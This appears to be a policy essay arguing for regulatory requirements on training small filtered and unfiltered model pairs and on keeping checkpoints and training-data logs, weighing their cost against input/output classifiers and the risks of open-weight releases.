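The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the model, where the data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, and how much compute they used. The required documentation does not include the order of the batches, the intermediate checkpoints or a model trained without the filtered text. A regulator could therefore have a full description of a developer's filter and still be unable to tell whether it had worked.

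Voluntary publication hasn't filled the gap. The largest published pairs with a stated size appear to be Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models and O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each model took less than 1/10,000 of the reference run's compute, and both projects came from universities, nonprofits and a government institute. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models from scratch on filtered data, but didn't give their exact size. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* had seen little about data filtering from the developers of open models, even though anyone can fine-tune those models.

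Without such pairs, outsiders will find it hard to judge developers' own accounts of filtering. Suppose a company says it tried filtering and gave up because the model lost too much useful biology. The loss could come from a careless filter that deleted half of all biology papers, or it could be unavoidable even with a careful one. To tell which, an outsider would need the filter's error rates and the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models on the dangerous subject and the neighboring harmless one.

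### Is this the best use of the money?

Small pairs make the most financial sense before the large run begins. Discovering a failed filter at 1/100 of full size is cheap, while discovering it after the reference run might force the developer to retrain for $1.04 billion. In that case, three pairs for $23 million would pay for themselves on average if they had a 2.2 percent chance of catching such a failure. A chance of that size is plausible, since one of Chen and colleagues' filters failed in this way.

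But if a filter failed, most developers would release the model with stronger protection rather than retrain it. If that protection cost $50 million, the pairs would need a 47 percent chance of preventing the expense to break even, so the case for them would be much weaker.

Developers can also spend the money from the start on classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These can cover many kinds of misuse at once, and a company can update them within days of a new jailbreak, whereas a training-data filter is fixed once training begins. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defenses they tested, including filtering, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text provided in the prompt. AISI found that filtering in protein models was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. As models get better at doing research with search tools,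 proof that a fact is missing from the weights may become a poorer guide to what a user can get from the system.

This objection is convincing for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, because users can remove the classifiers and nobody can recall published copies. Protection then depends mostly on what the weights contain. If a developer wants to publish the weights of a near-frontier model on the grounds that it lacks dangerous knowledge, using 2.2 percent of the training compute to support that claim seems reasonable.

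A rule would also have to avoid punishing developers for filtering their data. If every company that filtered had to train controls, the easiest way to escape the expense would be not to filter. If the rule covered only companies that claimed their model lacked certain knowledge, they might stop making the claim. The duty should therefore apply when a developer uses a model's missing knowledge to justify leaving out another safeguard. The developer could then either pay for the controls or keep the safeguard.

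Record-keeping is different because it costs little and nobody can do it afterward. A regulator could require every frontier developer to keep its checkpoints and an ordered log of its training text for a few years, without deciding in advance which subjects will matter. Developers would have reason to resist, since the log would be valuable to thieves and competitors and could help plaintiffs in copyright cases. Those objections justify secure storage and limits on who may read the log, but not deleting it.
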